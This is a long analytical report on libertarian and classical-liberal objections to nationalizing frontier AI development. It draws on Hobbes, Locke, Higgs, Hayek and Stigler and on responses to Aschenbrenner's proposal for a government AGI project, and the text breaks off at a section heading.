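# Libertarian and classical-liberal objections to nationalizing frontier AI development

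## What nationalizing AI means, and why liberals distrust it

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or industry to government ownership or control. Governments have nationalized railroads, mines, banks and telephone networks, often in wartime or after a financial collapse. Since 2024 some writers on AI strategy have argued that the US government will have to do something similar with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. They expect these companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They hold that only a government can safely build and guard such systems (the "security premise").

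Libertarians and classical liberals, who want to keep governments small or at least limited, are among the firmest opponents of nationalizing AI. Most of their objections are much older than AI.

### From contracts to ownership

A frontier AI company has three things that a government might want: researchers, computing clusters and model weights. The researchers know how to build the models, and much of what they know isn't written down. The clusters, which the company owns or rents, are large buildings containing many thousands of specialized chips. The researchers use them to train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at tasks such as predicting text and writing code. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company then runs the model on its clusters and sells access to it.

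A state can take some parts of a frontier AI lab more easily than others. It can occupy the buildings and copy the model weights, but it can't take the researchers' judgment or, short of conscription, make them stay.

Hard nationalization means government ownership or direct operation of AI companies or their work. Soft nationalization means government control without full ownership, through equity stakes, contracts, compulsory orders or release approval. The range looks roughly like this, from softest to hardest, with examples from other industries and earlier decades:

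| Step | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Influence over what the company builds | Palantir's software work for US agencies |
| Release approval | Power to keep a product off the market | Food and Drug Administration review of new drugs |
| Compulsory order | Power to direct production | A 1940 law that let the president requisition supplies from private firms |
| Appointments | A hand in management | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
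| Equity stake | Votes and a share of the profits | General Motors, 2009 |
| Full ownership | The company itself | The freight railroad Conrail, 1976 |
| Direct operation | Day-to-day command | US railroads in the First World War |

Only the last two rows are hard nationalization. The modern basis for compulsory orders is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. The Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic in 2026. Government equity stakes in AI companies became a serious proposal that year.

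The distinction between hard and soft nationalization grew out of an argument in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that Washington would set up a single AGI effort, "the Project," modeled on the Manhattan Project. Other AI governance researchers thought this unrealistic. Frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion of private money behind it and tens of thousands of people working on it, and several of the laboratories were deeply integrated into companies such as Google and Meta. Nobody had nationalized anything like that. These researchers expected the government to get what it wanted by adding controls one at a time, each in response to a new alarm. They called this soft nationalization. In one of their invented scenarios, US intelligence finds signs in 2029 that China is developing swarms of autonomous combat drones. Washington leaves the AI companies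 private but requires security clearances for researchers, puts officials on company boards and rations advanced chips by permit.

Readers raised two objections at the time, and both still matter. The first was that "soft nationalization" was too broad a term, because if it covers an ordinary contract or a reporting duty, most American industries are softly nationalized already. So it makes sense to exclude light rules, meaning general law plus narrow duties such as disclosure, with no license needed to develop or release a model, and to count a contract only where it gives officials real control. The second objection was that high costs and legal obstacles deter a government only while it regards AI as a normal technology. A government frightened enough of superintelligence would find the money and a legal route. This seems right, so opponents of hard nationalization can't rely on the argument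 that it is impractical.

### Liberals, libertarians and lobbyists

Classical liberals favor limited government, private property and the rule of law, and they accept a state that supplies defense and courts. Libertarians hold a stricter version of this view and accept a smaller state or none. Many libertarians start from the rule that nobody may initiate force against other people or their property. Under that rule, seizing a company's model weights is wrong for the same reason burglary is, whatever the government plans to do with them.

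The difference matters because the security premise is a claim about defense. A libertarian who wants no state at all can reject it on principle, but that doesn't answer someone who thinks the danger is real. A classical liberal already agrees that the state should defend people, and so has to argue that frontier AI is unlike an army, that a government project would defend people badly, or that it would threaten the people it was supposed to defend. Libertarians who accept a minimal state, with soldiers, police, judges and little else, are in much the same position. The arguments that critics of nationalized AI borrow from older writers are mostly of this kind. They concern consequences, so someone who worries about security can't dismiss them as a matter of taste.

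Business lobbies can sound like market liberals because they also talk about innovation, competition and red tape, but companies want government to do whatever helps them. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, gives examples in its summary of a book by the economic historian Robert Higgs. Some American business leaders did very well out of the restrictions on competition that the government imposed in the First World War. In the Second World War, a hundred firms got two-thirds of the war business, and thirty-three of them got about half. A fair test for telling the two groups apart is how they respond to a license or contract that would shut out competitors. A market liberal will oppose it, while a lobbyist's position will depend on who gets it.

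### Hobbes's case for a single power, and Locke's reply

The security case for a government project has the same form as an argument Thomas Hobbes made in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes asked how people would live with no common power over them. He found three causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, which makes people attack for gain; "diffidence", his word for distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation.

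Distrust is the main cause of war in Hobbes's argument. Even if nearly everyone were content with what they have, a few people who enjoy conquest would keep growing stronger, and the majority couldn't hold out for long by only defending themselves. They would have to gather power over others too, and Hobbes thought they should be allowed to, since their survival depends on it. This can end in war even if nobody in the majority is wicked. Agreements won't prevent it, because a promise that nobody enforces gives no security. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to hand over their force to one sovereign, strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

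The same logic applies to AI companies. Each might prefer to go slowly and test its models carefully, but none can trust the others to do the same. One authority over all of them could end the race. Barnett and Scher (2025) make part of this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. They compare a "US National Project" with a "Light-Touch" world in which private companies carry on much as now. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the national project, because it can impose safeguards and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and high under the light touch, because competing companies race each other and release their models.

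The same comparison also shows a weakness in the Hobbesian argument. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of "bad lock-in", which includes a lasting authoritarian regime, as high under a national project and moderate under a light touch. They rate the risk of losing control over the AI itself as high under both. They favor neither arrangement and want an international capacity to halt AI development instead. These ratings are two researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the one about war has a clear logic. Hobbes's sovereign brings peace to the people it rules. A US project would have authority over American companies, but it would still face China with no common power above them both. It would end the race among American companies and could well speed up the race with China.

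John Locke answered in the *Second Treatise of Government* in 1689. His immediate opponents were defenders of absolute monarchy, and section 93, the famous passage, doesn't mention Hobbes, though "the mighty Leviathan" appears a few paragraphs later. Locke agreed that people without a government need a common judge, but he argued that an absolute ruler doesn't give them one. If the ruler robs you, you have nobody to appeal to, just as before there was a government. Your position is in fact worse, because you have given up your means of defense to a person who has an army and a circle of flatterers. Locke noticed that supporters of absolute rule accepted that subjects need laws and judges against one another, yet treated it as sedition to ask what protects them from the ruler. They must think people foolish enough to take precautions against polecats and foxes and then "think it safety, to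 be devoured by lions."

People who quote the line often leave out how much Locke conceded. He wanted a capable government. His remedy for the lion was to give lawmaking to an assembly and to place everyone under the law, including the lawmakers. He also accepted the military case for a single commander. War "admits not of plurality of governors," he wrote, and he thought early peoples had been sensible to choose one leader against foreign enemies. His examples were the kings of American peoples and the judges of ancient Israel, who led in war but had little authority at home. He thought the trouble started in later ages, when rulers kept the power but stopped doing the job it was for.

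A follower of Locke doesn't object to defense itself, but would ask whether anyone could still overrule the people in charge of the Project. Its supporters can say that Congress, the courts and the voters could, since all three already check the US government. Critics can reply that none of them can check a program whose details are secret, and that a government with superintelligence might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has restrained rulers in the past. This is a strong reply, but it also applies to private companies. A company that reached superintelligence well ahead of everyone else would pose a similar danger, and the public doesn't elect its board. Anyone who cites Locke against the Project therefore has to explain what would restrain the company. The usual answer is rival companies and ordinary courts, but the strength of that answer depends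 on how closely matched the companies are.

### Emergency powers that stay

Locke worried about power that outlives its purpose, and Robert Higgs set out to document this in the United States in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a five-stage pattern that he called a ratchet. Government grows at its normal pace, expands suddenly in a crisis, levels off, shrinks when the crisis passes, and then resumes its normal growth. The shrinking is incomplete, so growth resumes from a higher base than the old trend would have reached.

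Higgs offered an explanation for each half of the pattern. In an emergency, the public wants action and has little patience for debate. A government could raise taxes and buy what it needs at market prices, but everyone would then see the bill. Conscription, price controls and priority orders hide much of the cost, so officials use them instead. After the emergency, agencies and the groups they serve resist cuts, but Higgs put more weight on a change in what people believe. They have lived under the controls without the worst warnings coming true, and those who ran the wartime boards remember them as a success.

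The First World War is the closest precedent for nationalizing a modern industry, and Higgs retold it for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education in *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999). Federal spending was under 2 percent of national output in 1914. During the war the government nationalized the railroads, the telephone system and the telegraph, and nearly did the same with ocean shipping. By the end of 1920 it had scrapped most of this apparatus, including the Railroad Administration, but it kept statutes such as the Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act, and a role in railroads and shipping. People also remembered the controls as having won the war, and when the Depression came, Roosevelt's officials modeled new agencies on the wartime ones. A writer at Econlib, another free-market publisher, finds the same ratchet, in which government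 keeps some of the power it gains in a crisis, in the growth of surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

The government returned the railroads and telephones fairly quickly but kept legal powers and habits of mind, so this record supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Higgs also denied that a crisis is enough by itself to make government grow. In the depression of the 1890s, unemployment reached 18 percent, yet President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local government and charity. Higgs accepted that government would have grown in the twentieth century even without wars, which makes it hard to say how much of the growth the wars caused.

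The precedent fits AI least well at the fourth stage, when government shrinks again. The First World War ended on a particular day, but it's much less clear what event would end an AI emergency, particularly if the fear is that a rival will catch up. The Cold War may be the better comparison. By Higgs's figures, US military spending averaged 7.7 percent of national output over four decades of the Cold War.

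### What planners can't know

Critics need a separate argument to show that a government would be bad at building AI, and they take it from Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that even a planner with the best intentions and full legal authority would go wrong. He pointed out that everybody plans, so the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should plan separately. The answer depends on which arrangement makes better use of what people know.

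Much of what people know is about particular circumstances rather than science. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Much of it is also lost on the way to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place, quality and timing, and those differences may be what matters. So Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn about the rest of the world from prices. In his example, tin becomes scarce. The people who use it don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. They see the price go up and use less, other people start making substitutes, and tens of thousands of people adjust without anyone giving an order.

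It is unclear how far Hayek's argument against central planning applies inside an AI laboratory. Hayek admitted that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and training a frontier model is to a large extent applied science on a few very expensive machines. Managers at each company already decide which experiments get the chips, as planners would. A Hayekian should probably concede that a government laboratory could train a good model.

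Hayek's argument is stronger on two other points. Several companies can try different methods at once, while a single project has to choose among them and learns less about the ones it passes over. And the hospitals, law offices and programmers who use a model are the ones who know what it is good for. This is the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, and a secret project would have little contact with it. But the security case for the Project is mostly about who should hold the most dangerous models, and Hayek's essay is of little help on that question.

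He also remarked that relying on experts only shifts the problem to choosing them, which becomes a political matter once officials do the choosing. He described monopoly, where planning passes to an organized industry, as a halfway house that few people like when they see it. A standing arrangement between the government and three or four favored AI companies would look a lot like that kind of monopoly.

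### Who regulation serves

George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Economists call this capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in his article. The term covers both agencies coming to serve the firms they oversee and firms coming to serve the officials who control them.

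Stigler started from the fact that the state, unlike firms, can coerce people. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products and fix prices. He thought that keeping out newcomers was usually worth more than cash. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, though a grant of half that amount would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners preferred the quotas, he argued, because they would have had to share a grant with every new refiner. The board that licensed airlines also kept out newcomers, and hadn't allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such policies because each of them loses too little to have good reason to study them, while the industry gains enough to study them closely.

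Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where highways were better. All three effects were statistically significant. The third is a little awkward for Stigler because it suggests that states also cared about damage to their roads, which is clearly a public interest.

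Later writers have narrowed Stigler's claim. Looking back after fifty years, a ProMarket contributor listed overclaiming as the article's first weakness, citing Stigler's most famous sentence as the main example. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. Rules that do some good on balance can still favor large firms, because large firms can afford to comply. An established company can bear the high cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can. The Dodd-Frank rules of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and many smaller banks left the business.

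The milder version is the one that fits AI. If the government had to approve each frontier model before release, and approval took months of expensive testing, the companies already at the frontier would face less competition from new ones. This could happen even if the tests were worthwhile and everyone involved was honest. The risk is higher when an agency oversees only one industry. Richard Posner, then a law professor, wrote in 1969 that commissions closely involved with a single industry expose their staff to strong pressure from interest groups (quoted on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, 2010). An AI regulator would deal with only a handful of companies.

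Stigler's theory applies less to hard nationalization, which leaves no separate industry to capture the government, although contractors and suppliers would remain. But it does cover outside influence on an industry. Stigler noted that the state sometimes singles out an industry to serve purposes foreign to it, and that regulation gives powerful outsiders a say in an industry's decisions. For example, many small communities got television channels because politicians wanted them there, even though this earned the industry less. With AI, the outsiders might want to influence what a model will tell people or which research gets done.

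### The four objections

Critics of nationalized AI turn these older arguments into four objections. First, a government that controls the most capable AI may escape its citizens' control and may keep the powers it took in an emergency, as Locke and Higgs would expect. Second, they expect innovation to slow, since a single project would try fewer methods and hear less from users. Third, they expect research to become politicized, with officials choosing the experts and the questions. Fourth, they expect AI companies to capture the government, or the government to capture the companies. This report tests these objections against seven cases, including the Manhattan Project, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 proposals for government stakes in AI companies.

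## The 2024 proposal for a government AGI project

The best-known case for a government AI project is *The Project*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 as the fourth part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and thought it would need one because "no startup can handle superintelligence." People in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a program, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing it into the mainstream.

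### The argument

It runs roughly like this:

1. AI keeps improving quickly. By 2027 or 2028 companies train models on clusters that cost more than $100 billion, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, start to automate software engineering and other office work.
2. AGI soon leads to superintelligence, because AGI systems take over AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million of them making a decade's progress in a year.
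3. Superintelligence decides who is militarily strong. By the early 2030s it makes the whole existing US arsenal obsolete.
4. Private companies can't guard, command or safely manage anything this dangerous.
5. Officials realize this, probably after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks critical systems by itself.
6. The government takes charge. The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress spends trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

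Aschenbrenner supports step 5 with the example of Covid. In February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously. Within weeks the whole country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects the response to AI to be just as late, clumsy and large.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, and one of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not." But he uses step 4 both to explain why officials will act and to argue that they should. Showing only that the Project would be expensive or badly run doesn't answer step 4, because he half expects that himself.

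### The five parts of the security premise

Step 4 is the security premise, and Aschenbrenner gives five reasons for it. For short, they are lead, theft, command, safety and proliferation.

He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. A single national effort could stay further ahead of China by pooling the scientists and chips that rival companies now split between them. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives this some support. It estimates that putting the country's computing under one organization would, by itself, bring larger training runs forward by about a year. That leaves open whether a state laboratory would use the chips as well as the companies do.

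A lead of a few months also matters more as progress speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a country six months behind would have agents that manage tasks about a third as long. METR also examined progress inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speedup. So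 step 2 looks more plausible now than it did in 2024. But this evidence doesn't show that a gap of a few months would decide a war, because an army needs time to turn better AI into working weapons, and an enemy with nuclear missiles can still threaten to fire them.

Aschenbrenner considers the risk of theft a sufficient reason by itself for a government project. If China copied a model's weights, the American lead would disappear, and a careful lab's precautions would stop mattering because China would have the same model. He thinks no private company can protect the weights from a hostile state that makes stealing them its top priority. Guarding them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, secure rooms and physical protection of the data centers. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024), he expected in 2024 that the labs would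 leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* makes the stronger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. The public version has redactions, so outsiders can't easily check that claim.

Juraj Bednar, who writes as a "somewhat" cypherpunk (someone who trusts cryptography more than governments), replies in *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I* that governments are not especially good at security and that companies with secrets this valuable can buy the best protection available. He is right that people tend to overrate intelligence agencies, and the Manhattan Project itself had Soviet spies in it. But a company can't prosecute a spy or threaten the country that sent one, and it sees classified warnings only if the government shares them. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason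 for the government to help guard the weights, but a weaker reason for it to run the lab, since agencies can protect a lab without choosing its experiments.

Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive or nonprofit board should have sole control of the most powerful weapon in the world. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with the final say over the nuclear arsenal. A company with superintelligence, he argues, might be able to overthrow the government. The US state, by contrast, has courts, laws and generals who would refuse an illegal order, and he argues that these have held up for a very long time. He says the special governance structures at AI labs collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

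This is probably his best point against a libertarian, but one of his own footnotes undercuts it. He remarks there that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president wouldn't need the generals to cooperate for the same reason, so the Project would weaken one of the checks he is counting on. The courts would remain, but they depend on other people to carry out their rulings.

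The safety argument applies Hobbes's argument about distrust to labs that can't rely on one another to slow down. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. He considers ordinary regulation too slow for the most dangerous period. He imagines someone having to decide, from ambiguous test results, whether to delay the next training run by three months amid intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government project would make such decisions competently, but he claims that leaving them to startups is worse. His example also shows how a government still racing China could end up taking the same safety shortcuts as the labs.

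Finally, somebody has to keep superintelligence away from rogue states and terrorists. Aschenbrenner proposes a bargain modeled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for giving up their own projects to build it. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the American effort. Private companies can help least with proliferation, since they can't enforce a treaty. But a government can enforce one without making the product itself, as the United States does when it polices chemical weapons and leaves the chemical industry in private hands.

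### Concessions, and a reply to libertarians

Aschenbrenner advocates the project reluctantly. He calls himself a big believer in the American private sector and says he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry. He thought the same about AGI until he joined an AI lab.

He doesn't expect literal nationalization, though he doesn't rule it out. He imagines a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government. He points out that this would involve private companies more than is usual for weapons of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. He wants Congress involved, which it mostly wasn't in the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials. He expects companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence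 once the world has stabilized, just as Boeing built long-range bombers for the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

These are real concessions, but the Boeing comparison makes the Project sound milder than it is. Boeing has competitors and its engineers can quit, whereas Aschenbrenner's labs would merge and their researchers would live under constant monitoring with less freedom to leave. The companies might keep their shareholders, but the government would be "at the helm," which brings this soft nationalization close to the hard kind. The promise about civilian uses also has no date. Private firms get their market back when the initial danger has passed, and the officials running the Project would presumably decide when that is. Higgs's work on emergency powers gives readers reason to ask who could overrule those officials.

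Aschenbrenner spends little time on libertarians. He says that perhaps a "true libertarian" would let Elon Musk and Sam Altman command their own nuclear arsenals, but people in Washington won't see it that way. His claim about Washington is a prediction about officials and doesn't address the moral question. His description of libertarians is a caricature, but a libertarian who opposes the Project does have to say who should hold a weapon like this.

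Bednar would prefer AI companies to work fully in the open, and he describes an even playing field as the alternative to giving the "good people" a head start. Aschenbrenner argues in a footnote that if American labs published everything, terrorists would get superintelligence, and so would China, which could then build more data centers and take fewer precautions. He compares this openness to abolishing government, which he thinks is more likely to end in tyranny than in freedom. He also doubts that a community of independent programmers could build AGI when clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and expects two or three leading players instead. However, he sees a use for open models that lag a couple of years behind the frontier, because they spread the benefits.

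The reply is strong if attack is easier than defense. Wide access does less harm when defenders can use the same model to repair their systems before anyone attacks them. The open-source position is harder to defend in the case of a terrorist with a new virus, because protecting people takes longer than patching software.

### Electricity, steel and the last secret step

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, grants that investment will grow enormously, that this will produce AGI able to automate all cognitive jobs, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. But he denies that a government takeover follows.

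He argues that the same premises would have implied a Manhattan Project for electricity. Electricity was immensely powerful and spread fast, and every tank and missile factory depends on it. Yet private companies developed most of it and still produce most of it. Much the same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. Governments buy these things, but often they aren't the largest customer.

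Tabarrok argues that nationalizing an industry is expensive and isn't necessary for keeping military secrets. Building a B-2 bomber requires electricity and jet engines, but a country with both still can't build one without the blueprints and the engineers. So the state leaves the early steps of production open and guards the last few. Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on nuclear weapons, which are the exception to this pattern.

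For Tabarrok, the kind of technology AI is depends on how much work lies between the model and the military result. Aschenbrenner had stressed that raw models are "hobbled" and need extra tools and training before they are much use, and Tabarrok uses this evidence against him. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 by itself solved about 2 percent, while Devin, a coding agent that adds tools to a model, solved between 14 and 23 percent. Devin's maker didn't need to own a secret model to have a product of its own. An army could likewise buy general-purpose AI and combine it with its own secret data, which it already knows how to guard.

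Tabarrok's argument is the best short one against the inevitability of the Project, but its comparison with electricity has a flaw. A spy who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who learns how a power station works still has to build one. States also sometimes guard a step well before the last. With nuclear weapons, they guard enriched uranium and plutonium, because those are harder for anyone else to make than the finished weapon is to assemble. States generally seem to guard whatever an enemy would find hardest to do alone. For AI that may well be training the model, in which case Tabarrok's reasoning implies that the government should protect the weights, though that is a much smaller job than taking over the industry.

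The argument also depends on AI staying hobbled, and the evidence from 2026 on this is mixed. In March 2025 the best models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model that can do the equivalent of several working days of programming can write many of its own tools. A thief could then use the stolen model to do the missing steps, so keeping those steps secret would protect much less.

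Models are still weaker at tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, which requires gathering context and using tools. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leading models scored 65 percent on average in October. A newer Claude model did considerably better the next month, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own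 staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times the figure in OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure in Google's.

Tabarrok's picture still fits a lot of military work. Planning a supply line takes local knowledge that no general model has, and the army can keep that knowledge to itself. The picture fits badly where a computer can check the answer, as in codebreaking and hacking. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and newer encryption standards don't share the flaws. Still, a finding like this is already close to a weapon when it leaves the lab, so there was no secret final step for a government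 to guard.

The same episode is awkward for Aschenbrenner's argument, because two private companies did much of what he thought only the Project could make them do. They told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The two labs also found such weaknesses independently, so a third could do so as well. The companies warned that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. Bringing every American lab into the Project would do nothing about a Chinese lab that made the same discovery.

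### Why build what the state will take?

Soon after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Anton Leicht argued in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’* that investors who believed Aschenbrenner might stop funding the technology he predicts. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, a company that gets close to AGI becomes a target for foreign spies and saboteurs, and if it succeeds, its own government takes over and leaves it few profits. Leicht asks why anyone would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in that. Companies might instead make enough progress to sell good products but stay below the level that alarms Washington.

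Investors have kept funding Anthropic so far. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and in November it sold shares to the public for the first time. Leicht's argument is about what happens when investors expect a seizure, and perhaps they don't expect one. He was wrong, though, if he thought the mere possibility would scare them off. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the S-1, the filing that warns buyers of a company's shares about the risks, also covers Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) says the filing may have left out the risk of a government takeover.

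Investors might also receive much less compensation than they expect. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the state takes private property, and Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but Porcaro thinks the government could pay far less. One special share in Anthropic lets a trust appoint most of the board, and another gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither carries any claim on the company's profits. If the government seized only those two shares, it would control Anthropic and could argue that it had taken almost nothing of economic value. Porcaro admits that this would be a novel legal move, that courts might be skeptical and that engineers could leave. Shareholders would certainly sue. They would still own their shares, but the company would be run for somebody else's purposes. If Washington did this to one lab, investors in the others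 would have to take Leicht's question seriously.

The first of Leicht's two further doubts is about timing. Aschenbrenner describes early AGI as fairly manageable, so it may not frighten officials, and he thinks the jump to superintelligence could take less than a year, which is too short for a slow government to build a huge project. Officials would therefore have to become alarmed within a narrow window. The cryptography findings support Aschenbrenner by suggesting that alarming results can arrive well before superintelligence. But the government's public response that week was to urge a faster switch to new encryption, and the labs remained private.

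Leicht also worries that labs fearing a takeover will hide their progress. They might understate what their models can do, or save up computing power for one large, unexpected jump. Labs have been more open than that in 2026, with some gaps. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study AI research inside the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. A company that expected to lose its lab would have a much stronger motive for secrecy than this ordinary commercial one, and the government would then know less about frontier AI at the time it most wanted to know more.

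### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on how trade with China affects national security. The recommendation was the first of 32 in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

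The proposal is milder than its name suggests, and on the scale of nationalization it combines a contract with a compulsory order. The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating," the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders manufacturers must fill first. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that such a rating doesn't let the government seize anything. But it would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells and for computing in existing data centers, which he thought came close to command and control.

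Ball's main complaint was that the Commission gave no reasons. As far as he could tell, the nearly 800-page report mentioned AGI nowhere else, and he suspected that somebody had inserted the passage as a trial balloon. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter likewise called the evidence "threadbare." Ball asked whether AGI is more like a bomb or more like electricity and computers, who would choose between the labs' different technical approaches, and whether the many foreigners who work at these companies could join. These are still good questions, and several are versions of Hayek's question about who picks the experts. Ball also doubted that anyone would need $100 billion data centers, a doubt that the companies' own spending has since undercut. The Commission borrowed Aschenbrenner's conclusion that a government project was necessary but left out the argument he had tried to make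 for it.

Other critics accepted a large federal program but objected to modeling it on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the national security site Lawfare, recommended the Apollo program as the model instead. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that the Manhattan Project had a single use in view, while AI has thousands. They say the leading country will be the one whose hospitals, schools, businesses and armed forces all learn to use AI well, and that a secret program can't teach them. They also think secrecy would make the public distrust AI, just as they believe the association with bombs made people distrust nuclear power.

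Some critics also doubt that the United States would win a race of giant projects. Such a race favors countries that can build power stations and data centers quickly, which China does very well. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. American export controls on chips help, but China can compensate by using more of its older chips or using them more efficiently. If these critics are right, Aschenbrenner's Project could damage the American lead it is meant to protect.

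The strength of the many-uses argument depends on the timescale. Technology takes decades to spread through an economy, and over that period Chessen and Martell are probably right about where national power comes from. But Aschenbrenner is worried about two or three years. If one side could build superintelligence and disarm the other in that time, having better-trained small businesses would matter little.

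Market liberals can use Chessen and Martell's case against secrecy, but the two also want a public program on the scale of Apollo, which they put at about $100 billion a year in today's money. It would include federal spending on education, energy, data and alternative research methods. They describe the most expensive models as critical national assets that need protection from theft, and they expect the government to work with the companies on security.

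## The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. In January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its laboratories, factories and secrets. Both sides of the argument about AI appeal to this history. Usually, supporters of a government project are thinking of the bomb, which the state built fast and kept out of private hands, and opponents are thinking of nuclear power, which they believe the state stifled. The same agency was responsible for both, and it could easily have done well with one and badly with the other.

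### The exchange of 2023

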